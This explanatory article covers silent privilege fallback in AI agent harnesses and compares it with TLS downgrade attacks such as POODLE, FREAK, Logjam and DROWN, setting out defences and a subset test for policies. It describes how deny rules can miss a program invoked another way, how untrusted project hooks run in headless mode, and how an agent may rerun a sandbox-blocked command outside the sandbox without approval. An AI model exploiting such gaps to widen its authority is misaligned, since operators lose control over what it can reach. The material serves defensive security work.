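# Silent privilege fallback in AI agent frameworks and the lessons of downgrade attacks

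## How an agent gets its permissions, and what a silent fallback is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a file editor or a web client. The model only produces text. A program called the harness reads that text, runs the actions it specifies and returns the results to the model. The harness also controls which files, commands, networks and accounts the agent may use. The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, sets these limits beforehand.

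In a silent privilege fallback, an agent keeps running with more authority than its operator asked for, without clear notice. This can happen when a safeguard fails to start, a setting is missing, or a less trusted file overrides a stricter one. A related and older problem in computer security is the downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes two parties use a weaker protocol, algorithm or login method than the strongest one they both support.

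### The path of a tool call

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The model outputs a tool call, a structured message that names a tool (here the shell) and supplies its input (the command to run). The harness then checks two kinds of settings to determine whether to run the command. A permission rule allows a particular call, denies it or requires a person's approval first. An approval mode applies to the whole session and determines which actions can run without a person's consent.

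Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents the order of these checks for its coding agent, Claude Code, and for the software kit built on it:

1. Hooks run first. A hook is a script that someone has attached to a point in the harness's work, and it can refuse the call outright.
2. Deny rules come next. A match blocks the call, even if a hook approved it and even in the mode that skips prompts.
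3. A matching ask rule sends the call to a person, or to code that stands in for one.
4. The approval mode then applies. One mode approves file edits inside the working directory; another approves nearly everything.
5. Allow rules approve whatever they match. File reads inside the working directory pass at this step with no rule at all.
6. Anything still undecided goes to a callback, a function in the developer's own program, which typically shows a prompt.

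Because the allow list is checked before the callback, a developer who puts a safety check for a tool in the callback and also adds that tool to the allow list for convenience ends up with a check that never runs. Anthropic warns that such checks are "silently bypassed". One version of the kit prints a warning about this at startup, but the warning does not cover allow rules that come from settings files.

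The approval mode can also have a second model review actions in place of a person. Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions instead. Anthropic has changed recent versions so that interactive sessions usually start in auto mode.

Instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts, but the harness enforces the permission rules regardless of how the model behaves. However, rules for shell commands match the text of a command, so a deny rule can miss the same program invoked in another form. Anthropic therefore tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary around the program.

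A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a container, that limits what a command can reach once it runs. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file tools run outside it, and so do hooks, which Anthropic notes have the user's full access. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses and found substantial sandboxing work in some, such as OpenAI's Codex, which builds a sandbox for three operating systems, and no sandbox in others, such as Aider and OpenCode.

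An agent's credentials are the last limit on what it can do. If the agent tries to change code stored on GitHub, GitHub checks the access token sent with the request, not the harness's rules. A broad token therefore gives broad authority to any command that can use it. One remedy is to keep the token away from the agent until a check has passed. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes software that confirms the agent is pushing to the configured branch, then attaches the right token and forwards the request.

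In headless mode, an agent runs with no person present to answer prompts, as on a build server. When an ask rule applies, the harness must therefore allow or refuse the action itself. In this mode, Claude Code refuses unless a rule, a hook or another program approves. OpenClaw, an open-source agent gateway, lets the operator choose the answer in advance with the "ask fallback" setting in its command controls, *Exec approvals*. The default is to refuse, but the operator can change it to allow.

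### Whose settings count

Rules and modes come from files, and several people may write them. Claude Code's settings scopes are fairly typical. In the order that Anthropic gives, with the highest precedence first, they are:

| Scope | Who writes it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | An organisation's administrator | Every machine the organisation deploys it to |
| Command line | Whoever starts the session | That session |
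| Project local | The user | The user's own copy of one project |
| Shared project | Anyone who can change the project's files | Every copy of the project |
| User | The user | All projects on the user's machine |

The shared project file takes precedence over the user's own file. This is sensible for a preference such as which model to start with, since a team wants its members to work alike, but it would be dangerous for permissions. The project's settings file comes with the download, and a stranger may have written it. Someone who downloads a project to look at a bug hasn't agreed to anything in that file and probably hasn't opened it.

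Claude Code treats grants and restrictions differently. It combines the permission lists from every scope, and a deny rule in any scope overrides an allow rule in any other. A project's deny rules apply immediately because they can only restrict, but its allow rules take effect only after the user accepts a trust dialog, which Anthropic says lists what the folder would grant. A project's settings file also cannot select the mode that skips prompts, although before version 2.1.257 any settings file could.

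Headless mode complicates this too, because it shows no trust dialog. Anthropic states that a headless run will execute a project's hooks even in a folder the user has never trusted, unless the operator starts it with an option that excludes the hooks. So the least trusted file in the table can start scripts with the user's full access when nobody is watching. The clearest risk is on a build server that tests code from outside contributors.

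### Requested policy and effective policy

The *requested policy*, *R*, is the set of actions that the operator intends the settings to permit. The *effective policy*, *E*, is the set of actions that the running system actually permits. The agent has excess authority whenever *E* contains an action that *R* does not.

A requirement for consent has to count as part of the action. "Delete this folder after a person agrees" and "delete this folder" must be different members of the set, because otherwise a harness could lose all its consent prompts without changing *E*. Comparing the sizes of the sets is not enough either, because a misconfigured harness can block an action the operator wanted while permitting another that the operator did not want.

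*R* is defined by what the operator intended because settings don't always do what they appear to do. For example, an operator of Claude Code might write a deny rule to keep the search tool out of one folder. The harness accepts the rule but never applies it to searches, because Anthropic designed the harness to check searches against the rules for reading files. The folder is therefore in *E* but not in *R*, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

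OpenClaw makes a similar distinction in its product, where one command displays the requested policy, the sources of the host machine's own policy, and the effective result. An operator who can see only the settings file has evidence about *R* but has to guess at *E*.

A *fallback* is the behaviour a system switches to when its first choice is unavailable. Many fallbacks are harmless, and some tighten control. For instance, when auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code starts the session in Manual mode, so the user gets more permission prompts. A *silent privilege fallback* makes the effective policy more permissive than the requested one without clearly telling the operator.

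The cause is often a check that could not finish. A system *fails closed* if it then refuses the action and *fails open* if it permits it. Claude Code's auto mode fails closed when it asks Anthropic's server for a safety verdict and receives none, so the harness denies the action. MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses includes failing open, and gives the choice of "the most permissive access control restrictions" after an error as an example. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to keep products working and support costs low, which would make failing open a design decision more often than a mistake. The old principle of fail-safe defaults favours failing closed.

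### Three ways authority widens

People often confuse silent fallback with two other problems because, from outside, all three look like an agent doing something its operator would have forbidden. They have different causes, which are found in different places.

A *permissive default* is broad access that nobody has narrowed. For example, a designer might install a harness and open a website project without changing the settings. By default, the harness runs any command without asking, and the agent reads a folder of tax returns while looking for an image. Nothing failed, since the system followed its settings, but the designer was wrong about what those settings allowed. Barbaste and colleagues found such a default in OpenCode, which allows most actions inside a project unless someone restricts them.

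In a *fallback*, someone first narrowed the agent's access, and some condition widened it again. For example, a company might turn on the sandbox for its build server, and months later an engineer might rebuild the server without a package that the sandbox needs. The harness then cannot start the sandbox, so it runs the agent's commands without one, even though the settings file has not changed. Fallback is hard to find by reviewing the settings because the same file can give an agent different permissions on different machines, or on the same machine at different times.

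*Accumulated approvals* widen access one consent at a time. A developer might answer "yes, and don't ask again" for a package installer in March, a database client in April and a deployment script in May. Each answer is reasonable at the time, but by June the agent can change the live database and publish the result without a prompt, a combination nobody has considered. Each approval changes both the requested policy and the effective one, so comparing the two reveals no difference. The added access shows up only in a comparison with an earlier copy of the settings.

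How quickly approvals accumulate depends on how much each one covers. In Claude Code, "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a lasting rule for the whole repository, whereas approval for a file edit ends with the session. In OpenClaw, a saved command approval applies only to the exact arguments and the directory where the person gave it.

The three can also be combined. For example, a sandbox makes a long list of saved approvals fairly safe, but those approvals become dangerous if the sandbox fails to start.

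### Degrees of silence

Silent fallbacks vary in how much notice they give, and the most extreme give no message at all. Claude Code comes close to this when a headless run meets a broken settings file. An interactive session would open a dialog, but the headless run in most cases skips the file, including any deny rules in it, and continues with the rest. Anthropic advises running a diagnostic command afterwards to see what was dropped.

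A program can also report a problem where nobody will see it. Claude Code warns at startup if it has skipped a badly configured tool server, but only when a person runs it by hand in a terminal. Anthropic explains that if a build system captures the error output, the warning does not print and the information appears only in a field of the machine-readable output. The agent loses tools and gains no authority, so this is not a privilege fallback, but a warning about a missing sandbox could be missed in the same way.

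The mildest degree of silence, and probably the most common, is a visible message that does not state the consequence. An operator who reads "Sandbox unavailable: missing dependency" learns that some package is absent, but not that every command the agent runs for the next six hours can read their private keys. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* guide said that if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code "shows a warning" and then runs commands without it. Whether that counts as silent depends on the wording of the warning and on whether anyone was there to read it.

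### Accident and attack

A fallback can happen without an attacker. The engineer who rebuilt the server meant no harm, and the agent might work for a year without misusing its extra access. In a downgrade attack, someone notices the fallback and deliberately creates the condition that triggers it.

The standard example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *RFC 7507*, published in 2015 by the internet standards body IETF, describes programs that reconnect with an older version of TLS when a first connection attempt fails. They did this to work with old servers. But a program could detect only that the connection had failed, so a network glitch could trigger the fallback by accident, and an active attacker could trigger it deliberately to weaken the connection.

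Unlike in TLS, the software inside an agent's boundary can itself try to get around an obstacle, so a fallback can happen without an outside attacker or a broken component. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside. The approval mode determines who approves the retry, and in the mode that skips prompts, Anthropic says the retry runs without one.

### What the evidence can show

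The histories of TLS, login systems and email show how attackers used fallbacks over many years, though they apply to agents only by analogy. Product documentation and source code show how a harness should behave when a safeguard is missing, but not how often one is missing. A security advisory proves that a particular control failed in a particular version, but advisories cover only the flaws that someone found and reported. Studies of large bodies of code can count fail-open handling without showing that it harmed anyone. Experiments and usage data can show how agents and people react when something blocks them, at least under the conditions tested. Direct counts of silent fallbacks in daily use are the hardest evidence to get, because operators can't report fallbacks they never noticed.

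## Theory: fail-safe defaults and a formal account of downgrades

The principle of fail-safe defaults comes from the era when many people shared one computer. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it among eight design principles and credits it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The paper states the principle as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A program starts with no access, and the designer lists the conditions under which it gets some.

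### Why a mistake should end in refusal

Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that designers will make mistakes, because nobody knows how to build a system without flaws. They argued that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, so it matters how the system treats those objects.

If a developer gives an agent a list of folders it may read and forgets the one with the test data, the first test run fails and she finds the gap within minutes. If she instead lets the agent read everything except the folders on a list, and forgets to list the one with a backup of the customer database, the tests pass and nothing draws her attention to the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder write that a mistake in a mechanism that gives explicit permission tends to refuse access, which is safe because people quickly detect it, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes access tends to allow it,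 which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Normal use rarely includes attempts to open files that should be off limits, so it rarely reveals this kind of error.

When a system wrongly refuses access, users complain and developers fix the mistake. A wrongful grant stays until an auditor or an attacker finds it, so most of the access mistakes left in an old system are probably wrongful grants.

Han (2026), in *Nothing Breaks*, uses the term "non-failing security regression" for a recent version of this problem, in which a change removes a protection but the service still starts, the configuration validates, the tests pass and clients connect. Han's main case is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Removing it causes no symptoms because the machines it guards against do not exist yet. A missing sandbox is nearly as hard to notice, since every legitimate command still works and some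 work better than before.

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to a mechanism's underlying implementation as well as its outward appearance. An operator's strict allow list follows the principle, but the harness's code violates it if an error handler runs the command when the list fails to load.

### Supporting principles and a counterweight

Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly included access during initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and a sandbox that fails to start on a rebuilt server fails during one of these phases. They were also sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, such as a saved "don't ask again".

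The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, which limits the damage when another safeguard fails. This principle is hard to apply to agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. Someone can work out which privileges an ordinary program needs because its job is known, but a language model can do almost any job, so its needs become clear only with the task.

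Strict refusal can conflict with psychological acceptability, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that protection should be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine. If a harness refuses too often, its operator may get tired of it and switch on the mode that skips prompts. The operator has then widened the requested policy, so no fallback has occurred, but the strict design gives less protection than a milder one might have. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that people make errors when they have to translate their protection needs into a very different specification language. The operator whose deny rule never applied to the search tool made this kind of error.

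### What counts as a downgrade

These principles specify which way a system should fail, but they don't provide a test for whether a running system has ended up weaker than it should be. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska et al., 2016) provides such a test for the protocols that two programs use to agree on a secret key over a network.

Such programs usually support several *modes*, meaning combinations of protocol version, algorithms and parameters. Each program has a configuration that expresses which modes it accepts and prefers. Call the two configurations *a* and *b*. The negotiation function, Nego(*a*, *b*), gives the mode that the two programs reach when no attacker interferes. A session is downgraded when all of the following hold:

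- The session has completed.
- It has a partner, which is a session in the opposite role with the same unique identifier.
- The protocol is supposed to protect that pair of configurations.
- The session's mode differs from Nego(*a*, *b*).

A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker who controls the network has only a negligible chance of producing such a session.

Only a completed session can count as downgraded, so an attacker who breaks the connection has not downgraded it. Refusing to connect is therefore always safe under this definition, which does not account for the resulting loss of service. The configurations are fixed before the first message, so they provide a standard that the attacker cannot alter during the negotiation. The definition does not require ranking modes from strong to weak, because any departure from Nego counts as a downgrade. In a more general version, Nego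 returns a set of equally acceptable modes, and an attacker may influence which one the two sides use as long as they agree on it.

Bhargavan and colleagues proved that if a protocol meets the definition, weak modes that the two sides would never choose on their own do not affect its authentication. The protocol can therefore keep an old mode for old partners. But they added that if both sides enable an entirely insecure mode, no sound cryptographic method can stop an attacker from steering the connection to it.

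### Which protocols passed

Most of the protocols they analysed failed in at least some configurations.

| Protocol | Use | Downgrade secure? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSHv2 with public-key login | Remote login | Yes | Both sides sign all the messages that determine the mode |
| IKEv1 | Private networks | Not in general | The authentication code omits the mode that the responder chose |
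| IKEv2 | Private networks | Not in general | The responder signs its own choice but not the initiator's offer |
| ZRTP | Internet calls | Not in general | The session keys do not depend on the version negotiation |
| TLS 1.0 to 1.2 | Web traffic | Not in general | The final check relies on keys from the negotiated mode |
| TLS 1.3, draft 10 | Web traffic | In part | An attacker could still force an older version |

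The result for SSH assumes that the server insists on public-key login, so it doesn't rule out an attacker pushing a user towards password login. For TLS 1.3, Bhargavan and colleagues developed two fixes with the protocol's designers, who adopted both in draft 11. In one, the server includes its highest supported version in a random value it sends to the client, even when it agrees to an older version. The client can then detect the downgrade.

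### Why a late check can fail

TLS 1.2 checks its negotiation for tampering. At the end of the handshake, each side uses a secret key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code, over the whole conversation and sends it to the other. If an attacker has altered the opening offer, the two sides hold different records and the tags should not match.

But the key for the tag comes from the exchange that the two sides have just negotiated. An attacker who has steered them to an exchange weak enough to break in real time can compute the key and forge matching tags. Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018) also note in *What's in a Downgrade?* that nothing authenticates the server's choice of algorithms before those last messages, which gives the attacker time to break the exchange. The Logjam attack exploited this gap.

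SSH avoids the problem because its signing keys exist before the negotiation and don't depend on its outcome. A check is only useful if the weakened mode cannot affect it, and the same should hold for agents. If a harness tests its sandbox by running a script that the agent can edit, the test is least reliable when the sandbox is missing.

A protocol can also detect tampering with the negotiation without a separate check. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment*, mixed a hash (a short fingerprint) of the negotiation into the session key. If an attacker changes the offer, the two sides derive different keys and the handshake aborts. In their tests, the attack succeeded every time without the hash and failed every time with it, and adding the hash required no extra messages. The paper concerns key-exchange components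 that are safe inside TLS 1.3 but lose its protection when a developer uses them in a home-made protocol. An agent harness assembled from parts could have the same weakness if each part relies on another to do the checking.

### A subset test for agents

The idea also applies to agents, using the two sets already defined, the requested policy *R* and the effective policy *E*, though this adaptation is not part of the 2016 definition. A fallback is harmless if *E* is contained in *R* (*E* ⊆ *R*). Otherwise it widens authority, and the excess is *E* \ *R*, the part of *E* outside *R*.

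For example, suppose *R* contains three actions: reading the project, editing the project and contacting one package server. If the sandbox fails to start and the agent can now also read private keys and contact any address, those additional actions are the excess. If the harness instead loses its network connection, *E* shrinks to the first two actions and the test passes.

The analogy fails in one respect, because both sides of a key exchange help determine the correct outcome. If a server supports only an old version of TLS and the client accepts that version, then the old version is correct. But a package missing from a build server doesn't change the operator's policy. If the machine cannot provide what *R* requires, the correct outcome is to drop the affected actions, or not to run at all, unless the operator has agreed to something else in advance.

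Software can already run subset tests on written policies. Zelkova, a tool from Amazon Web Services, translates access policies into logic and checks whether one implies another. To detect whether a customer's stored data is public, it compares the customer's policy with one that allows anonymous access. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents. A language model proposes changes to the agent's policy during a task, and a logic solver compares the old and new sets of allowed tool calls. The system automatically applies changes that narrow the set, but changes that expand it need approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes attacks hidden in the data an agent reads, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

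Progent compares written policies, so it compares an old *R* with a new one. If a sandbox fails to start, *E* changes but the written policy does not, so this comparison would miss the failure. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) calls a policy change non-expanding only if the new allowed set lies inside the old one in every context and at every time. A harness needs a similarly broad test that covers every machine it runs on.

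### When neither policy is weaker

A fallback safeguard cannot always be ranked as weaker or stronger than the one it replaces, because permissions form only a partial order, in which neither of two sets may contain the other. Suppose an operator asks for a sandbox in which commands can read the whole disk but cannot use the network. The sandbox is unavailable, so the harness uses a container in which commands can access only the project folder but can reach any network address. The container may well be safer for an open-source project, because there is little in the folder to steal, but it is worse for a secret product.

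Han found that some SSH clients support one family of quantum-resistant methods and some support another, and neither group's capabilities include all of the other's. An automated check that imitates one kind of client therefore does not detect the loss of the family that only the other kind uses. Agent policies have similar gaps. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) orders most parts of a policy so that an added restriction can only shrink what the agent may do, but it does not order masks that hide parts of a response matching a pattern.

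*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) measures a policy's permissiveness by the number of requests it allows. This count could be used to rank any two policies, but it gives the same weight to reading a help page as to deleting a database.

The subset test still works in these cases because it depends only on whether *E* stays inside *R*. The container fails the test because the operator did not ask for network access. The overview of Progent defines an expansion less carefully, as a strictly larger set, and calls everything else a narrowing. It therefore misclassifies a change that removes one permission and adds another as a narrowing. Such a change should need approval because it adds a permission.

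### What stopping costs

The subset test can show that a fallback has widened authority, but not whether stopping is worth the cost. Suppose an agent updates software every night on a company's build server, and its sandbox fails to start. The figures here are invented. Stopping delays the next day's release and costs $300. If the agent continues without the sandbox, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each night that something steals the company's keys, which would cost $400,000, so the expected loss is $200 a night.

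For a single night, then, continuing is cheaper. But a stopped job gets someone's attention in the morning, while a silent fallback can last for months. If nobody notices for 60 nights, the expected loss comes to about $12,000, forty times the cost of stopping once. In general, stopping is cheaper when

*C* < *n* × *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of stopping, *n* the number of unprotected runs before someone notices, *p* the chance of harm in each run and *L* the loss. With these figures, stopping wins from the second night on. Much of the case against silent fallback therefore depends on *n*, and a warning that somebody reads the next morning would remove most of it.

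The expected loss changes if an attacker has disabled the sandbox on purpose. The chance of harm that night might then be 1 in 20, which makes the expected loss $20,000 before anyone has had time to read a warning. A harness that fails closed avoids this loss, but it lets the same attacker halt the work at will, causing $300 of damage each time. Saltzer and Schroeder counted such "denial of use" as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information.

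### When a halt is itself dangerous

For some jobs, *C* is very large. If an agent controls the cooling in a vaccine store and its harness stops it because a permission check cannot reach its server, the vaccines could spoil by morning. That loss would outweigh almost any plausible risk from letting the agent run unchecked for one night. Stopping halfway can also do more harm than either finishing or never starting, as when an agent is moving records between two databases and neither copy is complete. Saltzer and Schroeder noted a similar problem with shared files, where withdrawing someone's access during use may severely disrupt their work. They described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

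This argument supports keeping a particular action available, but not lifting every restriction. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which people can use to get out in an emergency but nobody can use to get in. The operator of the vaccine store could similarly decide beforehand that, if the check fails, the agent may keep adjusting the temperature within a fixed range but may not run shell commands. That exception is then part of *R*, and *E* stays inside *R* throughout the failure. Few coding tasks need such an exception, since someone can usually restart a stopped test run in the morning.

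## The TLS record: fallbacks, attacks and repairs

TLS encrypts traffic between a client, such as a web browser, and a server. Its first versions were called SSL. SSL 2.0 appeared in 1995 and SSL 3.0 in 1996, followed by TLS 1.0 in 1999, TLS 1.1 in 2006, TLS 1.2 in 2008 and TLS 1.3 in 2018. Each connection opens with a handshake. The client sends a hello message with the newest version it supports and a list of cipher suites, which are named combinations of algorithms. The server chooses a version and a suite and replies with a certificate, which ties a public key to the server's web address. The two sides exchange the material for a shared secret key, and each then sends a Finished message, which carries the tamper-detecting tag described earlier.

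SSL 3.0 introduced that last check. SSL 2.0 lacked it, so an attacker could edit the client's list until only the weakest suite remained. Alashwali and Rasmussen describe how an attacker could get around the check by changing the version number in the hello to SSL 2.0. A server that still supported SSL 2.0 would then run the old handshake, without the check. The new protection worked only on connections that used the new version, and the same problem came back several times over the next twenty years.

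### POODLE: a retry outside the handshake

TLS has a built-in way to handle older servers. If a client offers TLS 1.2 and the server supports only TLS 1.0, the server replies with TLS 1.0 and the handshake continues. But some buggy servers failed when they received a hello with a version they didn't recognise. Users would have blamed the browser, so browser makers added the retries described earlier, which used older versions and could go down to SSL 3.0.

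Google announced a flaw in SSL 3.0's encryption in *This POODLE bites* (2014), when the protocol was nearly 18 years old. The technical advisory of the same name (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) called clients' retries with older protocol versions a "downgrade dance". An attacker who forced the connection down to SSL 3.0 could recover small secrets such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in to a website. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz found no reasonable workaround within SSL 3.0, whose only other kind of encryption also had known weaknesses.

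Neither side noticed the downgrade because nothing was wrong with the handshake that succeeded. Suppose a browser and a bank's server both support TLS 1.2, but the browser's attempts with TLS 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 all fail. The browser then sends a fourth hello that gives SSL 3.0 as the newest version it supports. To the server, this looks like a very old browser, and the Finished tags match because nobody has altered the fourth handshake. The Finished check missed the downgrade because it covers only one handshake at a time. Only the browser had a record of the earlier failures, and TLS gave it no way to tell the server about them.

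The advisory did not measure how many servers were exposed, but Censys' *The POODLE Attack and Tracking SSLv3 Deployment* reported that 96.9% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains supported SSL 3.0 at the time of disclosure. Only 1,186 of those roughly 560,000 sites (about 0.2%) supported nothing newer. Mozilla reported in October 2014 that about 0.3% of Firefox's HTTPS connections used SSL 3.0. Nearly every site was keeping a dangerous option that very few connections used. The 96.9% is probably a little high as a measure of exposure, because Censys counted every site that accepted SSL 3.0 without checking which kind of encryption the site preferred.

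### FREAK and Logjam: export-grade leftovers

In the 1990s, United States law restricted the export of strong cryptography. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 therefore included "export-grade" cipher suites with deliberately short keys, at most 512 bits for key exchange. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, and TLS 1.1 deprecated the suites. Mainstream browsers eventually stopped offering them, but many servers kept accepting them to support old clients.

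FREAK, disclosed in March 2015, weakened connections that used RSA, then a common method of key exchange. The attacker changed a browser's request for ordinary RSA into a request for export encryption, so the server replied with a temporary 512-bit export key. A server must not send a temporary key in an ordinary RSA handshake, but several widely used TLS libraries accepted one because they still contained the code for export suites. An attacker who had broken the short key could then forge the Finished tags. Breaking a key took hours, but many servers reused the same one for days.

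Karthikeyan Bhargavan and his colleagues found the bug by sending TLS libraries handshakes in which a message was missing, repeated or out of place. Six of the eight libraries they tested had serious flaws of this kind. Ordinary use would not have revealed them, since a correct server never sends the wrong message.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see which servers still accepted export-grade RSA. On 3 March they found that 26.3% of all HTTPS servers did, and 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trust. About a week later, the share among servers with trusted certificates had fallen to 6.5%. Among the million most popular domains, though, it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. A few large hosting companies changing their settings could produce this pattern, but the scan figures alone don't establish the cause.

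Logjam, from later in 2015, had a similar effect on Diffie-Hellman, another method of key exchange, but it exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than a bug in the browser. In a Diffie-Hellman handshake, the server signs the numbers it has chosen. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019; first published in 2015) explains that this signed message has the same format in the export and ordinary suites, and that the signature does not cover the name of the suite. A browser that had asked for ordinary Diffie-Hellman could therefore receive export-grade numbers with a genuine signature and accept them as valid.

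The attacker still had to break the exchange before the handshake ended. Adrian and colleagues showed that after a week of preparatory computing for one 512-bit prime, they could break, in a median of 70 seconds, an individual exchange that used it. The same preparation worked against many servers because they shared primes. Two primes accounted for 92.3% of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and many versions of the Apache web server came with the more common one built in. In March 2015, 8.4% of the 539,000 HTTPS sites among the top million domains were vulnerable.

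In both attacks, a browser could end up with an export-grade key even if its makers had removed every export suite from its list, because it checked the name of the suite but not the strength of the key it received. After Logjam, browser makers set a minimum size for the numbers a browser would accept. This rule applies to what the browser receives, so it works however the short key got there. Similarly, a test of what an agent can reach works whatever its settings file says.

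### DROWN: harm from a protocol nobody used

*DROWN*, by Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, showed that a server's support for SSL 2.0 could expose people who never used it. By 2016 almost no client used SSL 2.0, which was known to be broken. The usual view, according to the paper, was that leaving it on did little harm, especially for email, because it was better than no encryption. But if a server accepted SSL 2.0, its replies to an attacker's probes leaked information about messages encrypted to its private key. The attacker could use these replies to decrypt a recorded connection made with a modern version of TLS, provided that the connection used RSA key exchange and the same private key.

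The SSL 2.0 server could be a different machine from the one the victim visited. Many organisations used one certificate for both their website and their email server, and SSL 2.0 was much more common on email servers. Visitors to a correctly configured website could therefore be exposed by an email server that a different team ran. The basic form of the attack left the victim's handshake untouched, so neither end of that connection had anything to detect. A faster form used a bug in OpenSSL, a popular TLS library, and let an attacker interfere with connections as they happened.

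In March 2016, a third of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable to the DROWN attack. *DROWN* reports that 26% were vulnerable to a faster form of it, which took about a minute on a single processor. Aviram and colleagues had no reason to believe that anyone had used the attack before they disclosed it.

A related OpenSSL bug let a server accept SSL 2.0 connections even after its administrator had disabled every SSL 2.0 cipher suite, if the protocol itself was still enabled. In the terms used earlier for agents, the requested policy excluded those connections, but the effective policy allowed them.

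### What fifteen attacks have in common

Alashwali and Rasmussen classified fifteen published attacks, from SSL 2.0 up to a draft of TLS 1.3, by four features. The *element* is what the attacker downgrades: an algorithm, the protocol version, or the whole TLS layer, as when email falls back to plain text. The *vulnerability* may lie in an implementation, in the protocol's design, or in the trust model, meaning the arrangement of keys and trusted parties around the protocol. The *method* is to modify, drop or inject messages. The *damage* is "broken" if the attacker defeats one of TLS's main guarantees, such as secrecy, and "weakened" if the two sides end up with a less preferred option that nobody has broken yet. Their descriptions place six of the attacks as follows:

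| Attack | Element | Vulnerability | Method | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE | Version | Implementation | Dropping | Broken |
| FREAK | Algorithm | Implementation | Modification | Broken |
| Logjam | Algorithm | Design | Modification | Broken |
| DROWN (faster form) | Algorithm | Trust model | Modification | Broken |
| Forward secrecy rollback | Algorithm | Implementation | Dropping | Weakened |
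| Retry downgrade in draft TLS 1.3 | Algorithm | Design | Injection | Weakened |

Forward secrecy means that a thief who steals a server's long-term key cannot use it to read past sessions. Losing it causes no immediate harm, so that attack counts as "weakened", as does one other. The remaining thirteen count as "broken", but that number is uncertain because only six of the fifteen attacks had a working implementation. The rest were theoretical or came from measurements of real traffic, and for most of them Alashwali and Rasmussen assumed the worst case.

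Most of the attacks had to get past the Finished check. In FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, the attacker recovered the secret used to derive the tag's key. In the rollback to SSL 2.0, the attacker moved the connection to a version without the check. SLOTH exploited the outdated hash functions in TLS 1.0 and 1.1, which let an attacker make two different conversations produce the same hash. POODLE did not need to defeat the check.

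The scans counted servers that were open to attack. They can't show how many people lost data, and a successful downgrade leaves little trace.

### The fallback signal and its limits

Möller also worked on the repair for the browser retries, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015), better known as RFC 7507. When a browser retries with an older version, it adds a special value, which stands for no real suite, to its list of cipher suites. The value signals to the server that the browser supports a newer version and is offering this one only because an earlier attempt failed. If the server also supports a newer version, the retry was unnecessary, and the server must refuse the connection with a fatal alert.

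Old servers ignore cipher suites they do not recognise, so the browser can still connect to them. The signal distinguishes a necessary fallback from an unnecessary one, which the browser could not do alone. It doesn't identify what caused the fallback, so Moeller and Langley tell clients that fell back because of a network glitch to try again with their highest version.

The signal works only if both sides support it. Möller and colleagues warned that a browser and server that both allowed SSL 3.0 would remain exposed to POODLE if either lacked the update. The standard recommends that clients send the signal but does not require it. Moeller and Langley judged a fallback by whether the older version still gave acceptable protection. They accepted that when a new version is first released and problems are likely, falling back smoothly to the previous one may be better than failing to connect.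 They strongly recommended the signal for a drop to SSL 3.0, because that version's flaws had no workaround.

Strict refusal could also break a working service during an upgrade. Suppose a company runs ten servers behind one web address, and five are old and fail when they receive a hello for TLS 1.2. A browser reaches an old server, fails to connect, and retries with TLS 1.1 and the signal. If the retry reaches an updated server, that server refuses it because it supports TLS 1.2. The standard recommends updating the software on all ten servers first, with TLS 1.2 switched off, and turning it on only when no faulty servers remain.

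Moeller and Langley did not consider the signal a substitute for proper version negotiation. It made the retries safer but did not fix the faulty servers that had caused them.

### Binding the negotiation, and the TLS 1.3 marker

TLS 1.3, first standardized in Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018, RFC 8446), detects handshake tampering more reliably than earlier versions. When a server authenticates with a certificate, it signs the entire handshake up to that point, including the client's offer and its own choice. As in SSH, the signing key does not depend on the outcome of the negotiation, which closes the gap that Logjam exploited. The standard also removed RSA key exchange and all the symmetric encryption algorithms that its designers considered outdated.

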